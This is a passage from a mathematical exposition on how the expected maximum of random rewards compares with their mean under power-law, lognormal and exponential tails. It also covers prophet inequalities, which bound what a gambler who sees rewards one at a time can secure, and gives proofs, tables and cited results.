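For power laws, the gap grows with the maximum itself. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, in which a reward exceeds x with probability x^(−alpha) for every x of at least 1. For alpha above 1, its mean is alpha/(alpha − 1). R follows in four steps:

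1. Suppose the second-best reward is s. The best reward exceeds s, and it exceeds s × y with probability y^(−alpha), so it averages s × alpha/(alpha − 1).
2. The average gap is therefore 1/alpha of the expected maximum, and E[max of n − 1] = E[max of n] × (1 − 1/(alpha n)).
3. R is 1 for a single option, so multiplying up from there gives R = 2/(2 − 1/alpha) × 3/(3 − 1/alpha) × … × n/(n − 1/alpha).
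4. For large n this product is close to Gamma(2 − 1/alpha) × n^(1/alpha), where the Gamma function extends factorials to fractions, with Gamma(m) = (m − 1)! for whole numbers m.

*The Ratio of the Extreme to the Sum in a Random Sequence* (Downey and Wright, 1994) gives the equivalent formula for the expected maximum, Gamma(1 − 1/alpha) × n^(1/alpha). With 100 options, the approximation for R is accurate to about 0.1%. The factor Gamma(2 − 1/alpha) lies between 0.88 and 1 for every alpha above 1, so R for independent rewards is at most 12% below n^(1/alpha). The largest R that any dependence between Pareto rewards could produce is n^(1/alpha), since the best 1/n of outcomes averages n^(1/alpha) times the mean.

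The table gives R for seven distributions. The logarithm of a lognormal reward follows a normal distribution, here with standard deviation 1. A squared exponential is the square of an exponential reward.

| Distribution | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from zero | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Exponential | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 | 14.4 |
| Squared exponential | 5.06 | 14.3 | 28.8 | 104 |
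| Lognormal | 3.41 | 8.25 | 16.6 | 81 |
| Pareto, alpha = 3 | 1.97 | 4.19 | 9.03 | 90 |
| Pareto, alpha = 2 | 2.84 | 8.87 | 28.0 | 886 |
| Pareto, alpha = 1.1 | 7.78 | 62.9 | 510 | 272,000 |

For Pareto rewards with alpha = 1.5, the ratio R is 19.3 at n = 100. Increasing the number of options tenfold multiplies R by about 10^(1/alpha), which is 8.1 for alpha = 1.1 and 2.2 for alpha = 3. For exponential rewards, the same increase adds about 2.3 to R.

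A low alpha can matter when the random values are running times instead of rewards. Downey and Wright studied computing jobs that run in parallel, where the batch finishes only when the longest job does. If each of n jobs has its own processor, the batch takes R times the mean job time on average. A single processor would take n times the mean, so the speed-up is n/R. Downey and Wright quote measurements of Unix process times in which the chance of running longer than t falls like t^(−1.122). If that law held down to the shortest job, R would be about 57 for 100 jobs, and the speed-up from using 100 processors would be only 1.7, compared with 19 for exponential job times.

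### Why a lighter tail can give a higher ratio

With 100 options, R is 5.19 for the exponential and 4.19 for the Pareto with alpha = 3, even though the exponential has a much lighter tail. This is because R is the expected maximum divided by the mean, and a Pareto reward is never below 1. With alpha = 3 the mean is 1.5, so the guaranteed minimum is two thirds of the mean, and the advance chooser gets it too. The Pareto's standard deviation is only 58% of its mean, compared with 100% for the exponential.

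When both distributions have a mean of 1, the chance of a reward above 3 is 5% under the exponential and 1.1% under the Pareto. The Pareto is more likely to exceed a given level only if that level is above about 7.1, which either distribution exceeds about once in 1,200 draws. With 100 options, the maximum is seldom that high. The average gap between the largest and second-largest rewards is one mean for the exponential and a third of the expected maximum for the Pareto. The Pareto gap is therefore smaller until its ratio R reaches 3, at around 37 options. After that, each extra option adds more to the Pareto ratio than to the exponential ratio, but the Pareto ratio doesn't catch up until there are about 370 options.

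Removing the guaranteed minimum reverses the order. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness*, a 2015 paper on repeated choice, uses a shifted Pareto distribution, which is the ordinary Pareto reward minus 1. It starts at zero and exceeds x with probability (1 + x)^(−alpha). With alpha = 3, subtracting 1 lowers the mean from 1.5 to 0.5 and the expected maximum of 100 options from 6.29 to 5.29, so R rises from 4.19 to 10.6. The shift leaves the tail index unchanged, so R still grows as the same power of n. But the constant multiplying that power depends on the rest of the distribution, and with 100 options it can matter more than the power.

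### Tails between the exponential and the power law

The lognormal is heavy-tailed, but its tail falls faster than any power of x, so R grows more slowly than any power of n. For a normal variable, the level that one reward in n exceeds is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. For a lognormal reward, that level is therefore about e^(s√(2 ln n)), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. This grows more slowly than n^c = e^(c ln n) for any c > 0, because ln n eventually outgrows any multiple of √(ln n).

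The expected maximum stays close to this 1-in-n level for every tail that falls fast enough. *On the maximum of random assignment process* (2022) proves that, for such tails, it does not fall far below this level. The proof uses a slightly lower level that each reward exceeds with probability V/n. The probability that at least one of n rewards exceeds this lower level is at least 1 − e^(−V), which is close to 1 for large V. If a level hardly changes when the probability of exceeding it changes by a fixed factor, the lower level is almost as high as the 1-in-n level once n is large enough. The lognormal meets this condition, but the Pareto does not, since multiplying the probability by V divides its level by V^(1/alpha).

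Convergence is slow, though. For the lognormal in the table, at n = 100, the 1-in-n level is 6.2 times the mean and R is 8.25. At n = 1,000,000, the level is 70 times the mean and R is 81.

The squared exponential has a tail of e^(−√x), and its R grows like half the square of ln n, more slowly than the lognormal's. Even so, its R is higher than the lognormal's in every column of the table, and at n = 1,000 it still slightly exceeds that of the Pareto with alpha = 2. The lognormal's R is higher than that of the Pareto with alpha = 3 until n reaches somewhere between 100,000 and a million. If s is 2 instead of 1, the lognormal's R at n = 100 is 32, compared with 19.3 for a Pareto with alpha = 1.5. Someone comparing ten or a hundred options can therefore learn little about R from the tail index alone, because the chance of rewards near the 1-in-n level matters more.

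### Two questions about growth

How large R can be with n options and how fast R grows as options are added are two questions with different answers.

The first question allows a different distribution for each n, so R can approach the general bound n. Long shots achieve this, and so do Pareto and lognormal rewards. As alpha falls towards 1, the factors in the Pareto product above approach 2/1, 3/2, …, n/(n − 1), whose product is n. For lognormal rewards, R approaches n as s increases.

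For the second question, we fix the distribution and then let n grow. R still rises with n, but R/n falls to zero if the mean is finite. Peter Downey proved this in *Distribution-free bounds on the expectation of the maximum with scheduling applications* (1990). For a Pareto distribution with alpha = 1.1, R is 78% of n at ten options, 63% at a hundred, 51% at a thousand and 27% at a million.

Downey's proof relied on several convergence theorems. *On the asymptotic behavior of the expectation of the maximum* (Correa and Romero, 2021) gives a much shorter proof. F(x) is the probability that a reward is at most x.

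1. The expected maximum of n options is the sum of n gains, one from each option in turn, so E[max]/n is the average gain.
2. The gain from an option that joins k others is the area under the curve F(x)^k × (1 − F(x)). The height of this curve is the probability that the first k rewards are at most x and the new one is above it.
3. As k grows, F(x)^k shrinks to zero at every x that a reward can exceed. The curve also never rises above 1 − F(x), and the area under 1 − F(x) is the mean, which is finite. The gain therefore shrinks to zero.
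4. If the gains shrink to zero, so does their average.

For long shots with success probability p, the gain from adding an option to k others is (1 − p)^k. A small enough p keeps this gain near 1 for any given number of options, but for any fixed p, the gain falls toward 0 as k grows.

Other proofs show in different ways that E[max]/n shrinks to 0 as n grows. Papadatos (2016), in *On sequences of expected maxima and expected ranges*, arranges a reward's outcomes by rank u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and writes E[max]/n as the average of u^(n−1) times the outcome at rank u. As n grows, the weight u^(n−1) shrinks to 0 at every rank below 1, so the average does too. Downey and Wright split the mean at ln n. Rewards below ln n contribute at most (ln n)/n to E[max]/n, and rewards above it contribute at most their share of the mean, which shrinks to 0 as ln n grows.

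The expected maximum grows more slowly than n whenever the mean is finite, and no stronger limit holds for all distributions with finite means. Downey had shown that for any small ε, some such distribution has an expected maximum that grows at least as fast as n^(1−ε), which left open a limit such as n/ln n. Correa and Romero then showed that for any function g(n) that grows more slowly than n, there is a distribution with a finite mean whose expected maximum is at least g(n) for all large n. In their distribution, the largest rewards, which together have probability 1/n, contribute g(n)/n to the mean. With n chances to get such a reward, the expected maximum is at least half of n × g(n)/n, and doubling every reward raises this bound to g(n).

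A distribution of this extreme kind need not have a large R for realistic n. In the 2018 paper on nonnegative variables, Papadatos constructed a distribution with mean 1 that exceeds x with probability 1/(2x(1 + ln 2x)²) for x ≥ 1/2. Its R grows like n/(2 ln n), faster than that of any Pareto distribution with a finite mean. Yet at n = 100 its R is only about 19, compared with 63 for the Pareto with alpha = 1.1, and it becomes the larger of the two only beyond 10^20 options.

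In the classical analysis of the gambler's problem, the worst distribution may depend on n. *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics* (Kong and Murthy, 2026) instead keeps the distribution fixed while n grows, which suits a large marketplace where more buyers arrive but their tastes do not change. A single number is then enough for many purposes. Under a broad condition, the suitably rescaled maximum of many draws follows one family of distributions with one shape parameter, the extreme value index. For a power law, this index is 1/alpha, the same exponent that governs R.

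The values of R at every n determine the whole distribution apart from its scale, although a few of them give little information about the tail. Papadatos credits Hoeffding with showing in 1953 that the expected maxima for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on determine the distribution.

### Bounds from partial knowledge

We can bound R without knowing the whole distribution if we know some of its moments, its variance or how its tail behaves.

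**Moments.** Suppose the average of X^p is finite for some p of at least 1. The maximum raised to the power p is at most the sum of all the X_i^p, so its average is at most n × E[X^p]. Taking the pth root gives

E[max X_i] ≤ n^(1/p) × (E[X^p])^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the general bound R ≤ n. Using a higher moment makes the bound grow more slowly with n, and one can choose whichever p gives the lowest bound. For 100 exponential rewards, the bound is 14.1 with p = 2 and 6.45 with p = 6, while the true value of R is 5.19. A Pareto reward has finite moments only for p below alpha, so the exponent of n in the bound can approach the true exponent, 1/alpha, but cannot reach it.

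This bound holds for every n and any dependence between the options, even if the distribution changes with n. For a fixed distribution and independent options, Downey's result applied to X^p shows that the expected maximum grows more slowly than n^(1/p). If the variance is finite, for example, R grows more slowly than √n.

A direct limit on the tail also bounds the expected maximum. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* uses the same inequality as Lai and Robbins, which bounds the expected maximum by a level plus the sum of the rewards' expected excesses over it. For n shifted Pareto rewards, the resulting upper bound is alpha/(alpha − 1) × n^(1/alpha). With 100 options and alpha = 3, the bound is 6.96 and the true value is 5.29.

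If n independent rewards have the same distribution, with mean mu and standard deviation sigma, their expected maximum is at most mu + sigma × (n − 1)/√(2n − 1). This bound comes from Gumbel's *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range* (1954) and Hartley and David's *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation* (1954). One proof again uses ranks. The expected maximum gives the outcome at rank u a weight of n u^(n−1), while the mean gives every outcome a weight of 1, so the difference between them is the average of (outcome − mu) × (n u^(n−1) − 1). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-squares, which are sigma and (n − 1)/√(2n − 1).

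With 100 options, the upper bound on the expected maximum is mu + 7.02 sigma. It limits R to 8.02 for the exponential (true value 5.19), 10.2 for the lognormal with s = 1 (true value 8.25) and 5.05 for the Pareto with alpha = 3 (true value 4.19). A distribution reaches the bound only if its value at quantile u is a constant plus a positive multiple of n u^(n−1) − 1. For 100 options with sigma equal to mu, such a reward is below its mean about 95% of the time, never falls under 86% of the mean, and can reach 15 times the mean. The distribution that reaches the bound changes with n, so the bound doesn't contradict the slower growth for a fixed distribution.

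Without independence, the limit for 100 options rises to mu + 9.95 sigma. Bertsimas and colleagues reach it with a general form of the ticket example, in which one option, chosen at random, pays mu + sigma√(n − 1) and each of the others pays mu − sigma/√(n − 1).

The hazard rate at x is the density of rewards at x divided by the chance of exceeding x. For a machine's lifetime, it is the risk of failing now, given that the machine has lasted this long. The exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate. If the hazard rate never falls, R is at most the harmonic number H_n.

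The gap argument proves this. If the hazard rate is rising, a reward above a given level exceeds it by at most mu on average. The gap between the best and second-best therefore averages at most mu, the nth option adds at most mu/n, and the gains sum to at most mu × H_n. The proof uses only this bound on the average excess, so it also covers rewards whose hazard rate sometimes falls. If the average excess is at most b instead of mu, then R is at most 1 + (b/mu)(H_n − 1), which still grows only like ln n. Downey and Wright list several large families of distributions with this kind of growth.

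If the average excess is always at least mu, as with the shifted Pareto, the inequality reverses and R is at least H_n. The exponential is therefore the dividing line between the two cases. The ordinary Pareto meets neither condition. With alpha = 3, its average excess over a level t of at least 1 is t/2, which is below the mean of 1.5 when t is less than 3 and above it when t is greater than 3.

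If the distribution is known and has a rising hazard rate, the expected maximum can be estimated even more closely. *Information-theoretic convergence of extreme values to the Gumbel distribution* (2020) shows that the mean of −ln(1 − F) at the maximum is exactly H_n for every continuous distribution. A rising hazard rate makes −ln(1 − F) convex, so the expected maximum is at most the level that a single reward exceeds with probability e^(−H_n), or about 0.56/n. For 100 normal variables, this bound is 2.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected maximum is 2.51.

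### At the edge of an infinite mean

At alpha = 1, the Pareto reward exceeds x with probability 1/x, and its mean is infinite. Suppose we cap rewards at H, so that any larger reward becomes H. A capped reward still exceeds x with probability 1/x for x between 1 and H, and it equals H with probability 1/H. Its mean is the area under this tail, 1 + ln H, so each tenfold increase in H adds ln 10, or about 2.30, to the mean.

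The expected maximum is 1 plus the area under 1 − (1 − 1/x)^n from 1 to H. When H is much larger than n, this leads to

R ≈ n × (1 − H_(n−1)/(1 + ln H)),

where H_(n−1) is the harmonic number for n − 1, not the cap.

| Cap H | Mean | Expected maximum of ten | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 | 28.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 50.8 | 6.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.8 | 119.9 | 8.1 |
| 10^12 | 28.6 | 258.0 | 9.0 |

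R approaches 10 extremely slowly as the cap H rises. Coming within 1% of 10 would require an H of about 10^122, whereas ten long shots come that close with prizes of 450 times the mean. A long shot's mean comes entirely from one rare prize. Here each order of magnitude contributes equally to the mean, and several options can easily have similar rewards in the lower ones. The prophet takes only one of those rewards, and so forgoes more of the total than with long shots. At H = 1,000 the ratio is 6.4, which is 73% of 8.83, the highest ratio that ten options with rewards between 1 and 1,000 can reach.

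Without a cap, R is undefined. The mean is infinite, and the maximum is at least as large as any one reward, so the expected maximum is infinite too, and R is infinity divided by infinity. As Gumbel noted, the expected maximum exists only if the mean does. The difference E[max X_i] − mu is also undefined, because it is infinity minus infinity. One option with an infinite mean is enough to make both undefined, even if all the others have finite means.

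When the uncapped distribution has an infinite mean, a value of R means little unless the cap is also stated. R approaches n as the cap rises, but every real reward has some cap, if only the total amount of money in the world, and the table shows that R can be well below n even with a cap of a million.

Other comparisons are still possible when the mean is infinite. With alpha = 1 and no cap, half of all rewards exceed 2, and the largest of 100 exceeds 145 half of the time, so foresight multiplies the median by 72. The largest reward can also be compared with the total of all n. When the mean is finite, R/n is the expected maximum divided by the expected total. Downey and Wright proved that, if the variance is also finite or the tail follows a power law with alpha above 1, the largest reward's average share of the total approaches R/n, and so shrinks to zero as n grows.

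For alpha below 1, the largest reward's share of the total does not shrink to zero as the number of rewards grows. Downey and Wright cite an earlier theorem showing that the total divided by the largest reward averages 1/(1 − alpha) in the limit. With alpha = 1/2, the total of a million rewards is on average about twice the largest one. At alpha = 1, the average share shrinks to zero, but as rewards keep arriving, there will repeatedly be times when a single reward makes up almost the entire total.

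## How much of the gap can be closed by seeing rewards one at a time?

A gambler who sees independent rewards one at a time can get, on average, more than half of the expected maximum. This result, called the prophet inequality, holds for any number of nonnegative rewards in any order, provided that the gambler knows their distributions and the means are finite. Hill and Kertz sharpened Garling's earlier result, which guaranteed at least half. The gambler falls short of the expected maximum only because they can't return to rejected rewards. If they could, they would look at every reward and take the largest.

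### One threshold is enough

The gambler can get half of the expected maximum by accepting the first reward above T = E[max X_i]/2. Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a single threshold suffices. *Recent Developments in Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Foncea and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof by Robert Kleinberg and Matthew Weinberg, which goes roughly as follows. Let M be the largest reward and q the probability that M exceeds T.

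1. The gambler accepts a reward with probability q. Split that reward into T and the excess over T. The T part is worth qT on average.
2. The gambler reaches option i unless an earlier reward exceeded T, so the chance of reaching it is at least 1 − q. This depends only on the earlier rewards, which are independent of X_i. Option i therefore adds an average excess of at least (1 − q) × E[(X_i − T)^+].
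3. By the inequality of Lai and Robbins, E[M] is at most T plus the sum of the expected excesses. Those excesses therefore add up to at least E[M] − T.
4. The gambler's expected reward is at least qT + (1 − q)(E[M] − T). If T = E[M]/2, then T and E[M] − T are both E[M]/2, and so is the total, whatever q is.

If some reward is likely to exceed T, the gambler will probably collect at least T. If not, the gambler will probably still be waiting when a large reward comes.

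Step 4 also shows how much the gambler can lose by setting the wrong threshold. For any T, the gambler gets on average at least the smaller of T and E[M] − T. A gambler who overestimates E[M] by 20% and sets T at half the estimate has a threshold of 60% of E[M], and still gets at least 40% of E[M] on average.

No rule can guarantee the gambler more than half of the prophet's expected reward. When a sure reward of 1 comes before a reward that pays 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, the gambler expects 1 and the prophet expects 2 − p. The gambler's share therefore approaches one half as p approaches 0.

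A single threshold is seldom the best rule, though. With only one option left, for example, the gambler should accept any reward. The textbook by Correa and colleagues derives the best rule by working backwards from the last option, where the expected payoff is that option's mean. At each earlier option, the gambler should accept the reward if it exceeds the expected payoff from continuing. The expected payoff on reaching that option is therefore the average of whichever is larger, the reward or the expected payoff from continuing.

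For ten exponential rewards with mean 1, the gambler's best expected reward is 1 with one reward left, 1.37 with two, 1.62 with three and 2.53 with all ten. The expected maximum is 2.93, so the gambler gets 86% of it. The advance chooser gets 1, so seeing the rewards one at a time closes 79% of the gap between the advance chooser and the prophet.

### What the gambler gains over the advance chooser

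The expected maximum is R × mu, so by the prophet inequality the gambler can expect more than R/2 times mu, the best single expected value. When R is 10, that is more than five times what the advance chooser can expect. The bound is of little use when R is below 2, because the gambler can always expect at least mu.

The gambler often does much better than this. With identical long shots, the gambler accepts the first prize and does as well as the prophet, because all the prizes are the same size. With ten long shots and p = 0.001, both expect 9.96, while the advance chooser expects 1. The gambler also matches the prophet on the all-or-nothing options that maximize R when rewards have a cap. Seeing rewards one at a time can therefore close the whole gap even when the gap is largest.

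The gambler loses half only if the prizes differ in size and the rarer, larger ones come later. This can happen even when R is high. Suppose 100 options each have a 10% chance of paying 10, and then ten more each have a one-in-a-million chance of paying a million. Every option has mean 1. The first hundred almost always include a 10, and the last ten are together worth about 10 on average. The prophet expects nearly the sum of the two, about 20, because losing a 10 is negligible when the prize is a million. The gambler must either take a 10 or give it up for the last ten options, and so expects about 10. R is therefore about 20, and the gambler gets almost exactly R/2 times the best mean.

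### Rewards with a cap

The gambler's guarantee improves if rewards cannot be arbitrarily large. Suppose independent rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let x be the expected reward of the gambler's best rule. Then

E[max X_i] ≤ 2x − x².

Hill (1983), in *Prophet inequalities and order selection in optimal stopping problems*, determined every possible pair of values for the gambler and the prophet in this setting. The upper bound has a short proof:

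1. The value of continuing never exceeds x, because the gambler could have skipped ahead from the start. The gambler therefore accepts any reward above x.
2. Replace each reward above x with a random choice between x and 1 that has the same average. The gambler would accept either, so their expected reward stays the same. The expected maximum does not fall, by the same convexity argument as for capped rewards earlier.
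3. Now every reward is either 1 or at most x. A gambler who accepts only a 1 gets the probability that at least one appears, so this probability is at most x.
4. The maximum is therefore 1 with probability at most x, and otherwise at most x. Its average is at most x + (1 − x)x = 2x − x².

A sure reward of x followed by one that pays 1 with probability x reaches the bound. The difference between prophet and gambler is then x − x², which is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals the earlier limit of a quarter of the range. Hill and Kertz (1981), in *Additive comparisons of stop rule and supremum expectations*, noted that a payment of an eighth of the range from the prophet to the gambler would therefore make the game at least fair to the gambler. An eighth is enough because the prophet loses the same amount that the gambler gains, which reduces the difference by a quarter of the range.

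If the expected maximum is close to the cap, the gambler's expected reward must be close to it too. Solving the inequality for x gives x ≥ 1 − √(1 − E[max X_i]). For example, when the expected maximum is 99% of the cap, the gambler's expected reward is at least 90% of the cap.

A limit on variance helps less. Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi (2024), in *Optimal single threshold stopping rules and sharp prophet inequalities*, report a 1997 result by Kennedy and Kertz for independent rewards whose standard deviations are at most sigma. The gambler's loss relative to the prophet is at most sigma × √(n − 1)/2. The advance chooser's loss can be about 1.4 times this bound. Even when the gambler sees the rewards one at a time, the worst loss still grows like the square root of n.

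### Rewards that depend on one another

The factor of 2 relies on independence. Suppose there are four rewards and the first is always 1. Each later reward is either double the previous one or zero, with equal probability, and after a zero all the rest are zero. Every reward has mean 1, and the gambler expects 1 under any rule, because the expected value of continuing always equals the current reward. The prophet takes the last nonzero reward, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and 4 or 8 with probability 1/8 each. This averages 2.5, so seeing the rewards one at a time closes none of the gap in this game.

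Each further doubling adds 1/2 to the prophet's average, so a game that can reach 1,024 gives the prophet 6. Smaller steps make the prophet's advantage larger. If each reward is m times the last with probability 1/m and otherwise zero, every step adds 1 − 1/m. With n rewards there are n − 1 steps. Scaling the game so that its largest reward is 1 and its first is x gives m = x^(−1/(n−1)), and the prophet's average is

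x[1 + (n − 1)(1 − x^(1/(n−1)))].

Hill and Kertz (1983), in *Stop rule inequalities for uniformly bounded sequences of random variables*, proved that this is the largest possible expected maximum of n rewards between 0 and 1, whether or not they are independent, when the gambler's best rule is worth x. As n grows, the bound approaches x(1 + ln(1/x)).

The ratio of prophet to gambler can therefore grow with the logarithm of the range. If the cap is 1,000 times the gambler's expected reward, the ratio is below 7.9, and if it is a million times, the ratio is below 14.8. The advance chooser can do far worse when rewards are dependent. For example, mutually exclusive prizes, each worth 1,000 times the best mean, can raise R to 1,000. The gambler loses nothing in that case, because only one prize appears and the gambler can take it.

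When rewards can be dependent, the largest difference for n rewards is (1 − 1/n)^n, which equals 1/4 for two rewards and rises towards 1/e, or about 0.37, as n grows. Allaart (2005), in *Prophet regions for discounted, uniformly bounded random variables*, studied rewards that count for less the later they arrive. If each step multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor delta of at most 27/32, the largest difference is delta/4 with or without dependence, because the prophet's gain from a long build-up no longer makes up for the discounting. At delta = 0.99, dependence can raise the largest difference from about 0.25 to 0.32.

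### Identical distributions

If the n rewards are independent and all have the same distribution, the gambler can't face a sure 1 followed by a long shot, and the guarantee rises well above half. A gambler who accepts the first reward in the top 1/n of the distribution gets, on average, at least 63% of the expected maximum. Such a reward appears with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is at least 1 − 1/e. When one appears, its expected value is the average of the top 1/n of outcomes, which is at least the expected maximum.

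This rule accepts the same share of outcomes throughout, although rejecting a good reward is less risky early on, when many chances remain. A better rule accepts a small share at first and a larger share later. In 2017, Correa, Foncea and others found a schedule of shares that depends only on n and guarantees about 74.5% of the expected maximum for every distribution.

In their later survey, Correa and colleagues explain how it works. Let A(s) be the average amount the gambler collects at one step by accepting the top share s of outcomes, counting a rejection as zero. The prophet's expected reward is the average of n × A(s) when s is random with density (n − 1)(1 − s)^(n−2). The gambler divides the range of s from 0 to 1 into n intervals and draws the share for step i at random from interval i. Later steps matter less, because the gambler may already have stopped. The gambler chooses the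 intervals to offset this, so that each part of the prophet's average contributes the same fraction of its value to the gambler's expected reward. The gambler's expected reward is therefore that fraction of the prophet's.

No rule can guarantee more for all n. Hill and Kertz (1982) found the worst distribution for each n in *Comparisons of Stop Rule and Supremum Expectations of I.I.D. Random Variables*. Kertz showed in 1986 that the gambler's share in these cases approaches 1/beta ≈ 0.7454 as n grows, where beta ≈ 1.3415 is the number for which the integral of 1/(y(1 − ln y) + beta − 1) from 0 to 1 equals 1. For identically distributed rewards between 0 and 1, the largest difference is 0.0625 with two rewards and about 0.111 with ten thousand, less than half of the 0.25 possible when the distributions differ.

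Part of this improvement comes from changing the threshold over time. Goldenshluger and colleagues note that one fixed threshold guarantees only half the prophet's expected reward, even when the distributions are identical, unless the gambler may break ties at random. For example, suppose two options each pay 1 or 2 with equal probability. A gambler who accepts a first reward of 2 and otherwise takes the second averages 1.75, the same as the prophet. With one fixed threshold and no random tie-breaking, the gambler averages at most 1.5.

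Options with different distributions are almost as favorable if the gambler can choose their order. In the running example, a gambler who looks at the long shot first gets as much as the prophet. Hill showed that choosing the order can at most double the gambler's expected reward, and that the best order fixed in advance is as good as any that adapts to the rewards seen so far.

*Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (Peng and Tang, 2026) gives a rule that guarantees 0.745 of the expected maximum for any independent options. The rule draws a random arrival time for each option and sets thresholds so that the gambler accepts any given reward with probability 0.745 times its chance of being the largest. No rule for choosing the order can beat the limit for identical distributions, and this guarantee is within 0.0005 of that limit. If the order is random instead of chosen,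 no rule can guarantee more than 0.7235.

### Power-law tails

The 0.745 limit comes from a distribution that changes with the number of rewards, n. If the distribution stays fixed as n grows, the gambler does somewhat better, and the tail index determines the limit. For Pareto rewards of at least 1 with tail index alpha above 1, let g = 1/alpha and let v_k be the gambler's expected reward with k rewards left.

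1. One more reward raises the value by its expected excess over v_k, which is v_k^(1−alpha)/(alpha − 1).
2. When v_k is large, this raises v_k^alpha by about alpha/(alpha − 1), or 1/(1 − g), each time.
3. After n rewards, v_n is therefore about (1 − g)^(−g) × n^g.
4. The prophet's expected reward is about Gamma(1 − g) × n^g, so the gambler's share approaches (1 − g)^(−g)/Gamma(1 − g).

This limit first appeared in *The Asymptotic Behavior of the Reward Sequence in the Optimal Stopping* (Kennedy and Kertz, 1991). Kong and Murthy show that it holds for every power-law tail with a finite mean. For lighter tails, the share approaches 1 under the same broad condition on how the maximum behaves. The table lists expected rewards as multiples of the mean and shares as fractions of the prophet's reward.

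| Distribution | Gambler, n = 100 | Prophet (R), n = 100 | Advance chooser's share, n = 100 | Gambler's share, n = 100 | Gambler's share in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.64 | 5.19 | 0.193 | 0.895 | 1 |
| Pareto, alpha = 3 | 3.57 | 4.19 | 0.238 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Pareto, alpha = 2 | 7.14 | 8.87 | 0.113 | 0.805 | 0.798 |
| Pareto, alpha = 1.5 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 0.052 | 0.783 | 0.776 |
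| Pareto, alpha = 1.1 | 53.1 | 62.9 | 0.016 | 0.845 | 0.842 |

The gambler's share of the prophet's reward is lowest, at about 0.776, when alpha is near 1.5. It rises again for heavier tails and approaches 1 as alpha falls to 1, while the advance chooser's share keeps falling towards 1/n.

Two effects explain why moderately heavy tails are worst for the gambler. One is that the gambler may stop too early and miss an enormous reward. Kennedy and Kertz proved that, of n power-law rewards, an average of 1 − 1/alpha exceed the value v_n in the limit. With k rewards left, the gambler therefore accepts the next one with probability of about (1 − 1/alpha)/k. Multiplying the chances of rejection gives a probability of s^(1−1/alpha) that the gambler is still waiting when a fraction s of the rewards is left. An enormous reward is equally likely to come at any time, so the gambler catches it with probability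 1/(2 − 1/alpha). A heavier tail makes it worth waiting longer, so this probability rises from 60% for alpha = 3 to 75% for alpha = 1.5 and 92% for alpha = 1.1.

The other effect is how much the gambler loses by missing the largest reward. The second-best reward averages 1 − 1/alpha times the best, which is 67% for alpha = 3 but only 9% for alpha = 1.1. With a light tail, the gambler often misses the largest reward but gets something close to it. With a very heavy tail, the largest reward is far above the others, but the gambler rarely misses it, much as with long shots. For tails in between, the gambler misses it fairly often and loses a lot each time.

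The shares for power laws are already near their limits at n = 100. The shares for exponential rewards converge much more slowly, and with a million rewards the gambler is still 4% below the prophet.

### What the gambler has to know

Using the best rule requires knowing the whole distribution of every option, but guaranteeing half the expected maximum requires knowing only that expected value. For continuous rewards, the median of the maximum also works as a threshold, because q is then 1/2 and the bound in step 4 of the first proof is again E[M]/2. With heavy tails, the median is much easier to estimate from past cases, because the mean depends on rare, huge values. For example, the largest of 100 Pareto rewards with alpha = 1.1 has a median of about 92 and a mean of about 690.

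Even with only one past observation of each option, using the largest observation as the threshold also guarantees half of the expected maximum. Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg first gave this rule, and *Single-Sample Prophet Inequalities*, a 2026 paper, includes it.

For identical distributions, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities*, compare what different kinds of knowledge can guarantee:

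| What the gambler knows besides n | Guaranteed share of the expected maximum |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 0.368 |
| One past observation per reward | 0.671 |
| One well-chosen quantile, for large n | 0.686 |
| The expected maximum | 0.7419 |
| The whole distribution | 0.7454 |

The figure of 0.368 is 1/e. A gambler with no knowledge of the distribution can reach it by rejecting roughly the first 37% of rewards and then accepting the first one larger than all before it. This rule picks the largest reward with probability at least 1/e, and no rule can guarantee more for large n.

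The gambler may also know that one of k candidate distributions applies, but not which one. *Prophet Inequalities for Mixtures of I.I.D. Random Variables* (Fischer and Schewior, 2026) shows that the best guarantee falls towards 1/e as k grows, and that its advantage over 1/e shrinks roughly like k^(−2/3).

When rewards depend on the same unknown conditions, early rewards are evidence about later ones. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards. With suitable numbers filled in, normal conditions make each reward 100 with probability 1% and otherwise zero. With probability 1 in 10,000, conditions are exceptional, and each reward is a million with probability 1% and otherwise 100. A zero proves that conditions are normal, so the gambler should accept the next 100. If the first reward is 100, it is worth waiting for a million. A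 gambler who learns this way expects about 5, compared with 4 for one who ignores past rewards and 6 for the prophet.

If the options also have different distributions under each of k possible conditions, the best guarantee is only between 1/(2k) and 1/k. A shared condition that the gambler cannot observe can therefore greatly reduce this guarantee.

**Knowing only the expected maximum.** Feng and colleagues' rule for identical distributions uses a threshold that starts at about 74% of the expected maximum and falls to zero, slowly at first and faster near the end, along a curve made of forty straight pieces. Before seeing any rewards, the gambler draws one random number U between 0 and 1. They then compare reward i with the height of the curve at time (i − U)/n, and take the last reward if they have rejected all the others. The rule assumes that the rewards are independent and that n and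 the expected maximum are known exactly, but it needs no information about the tail.

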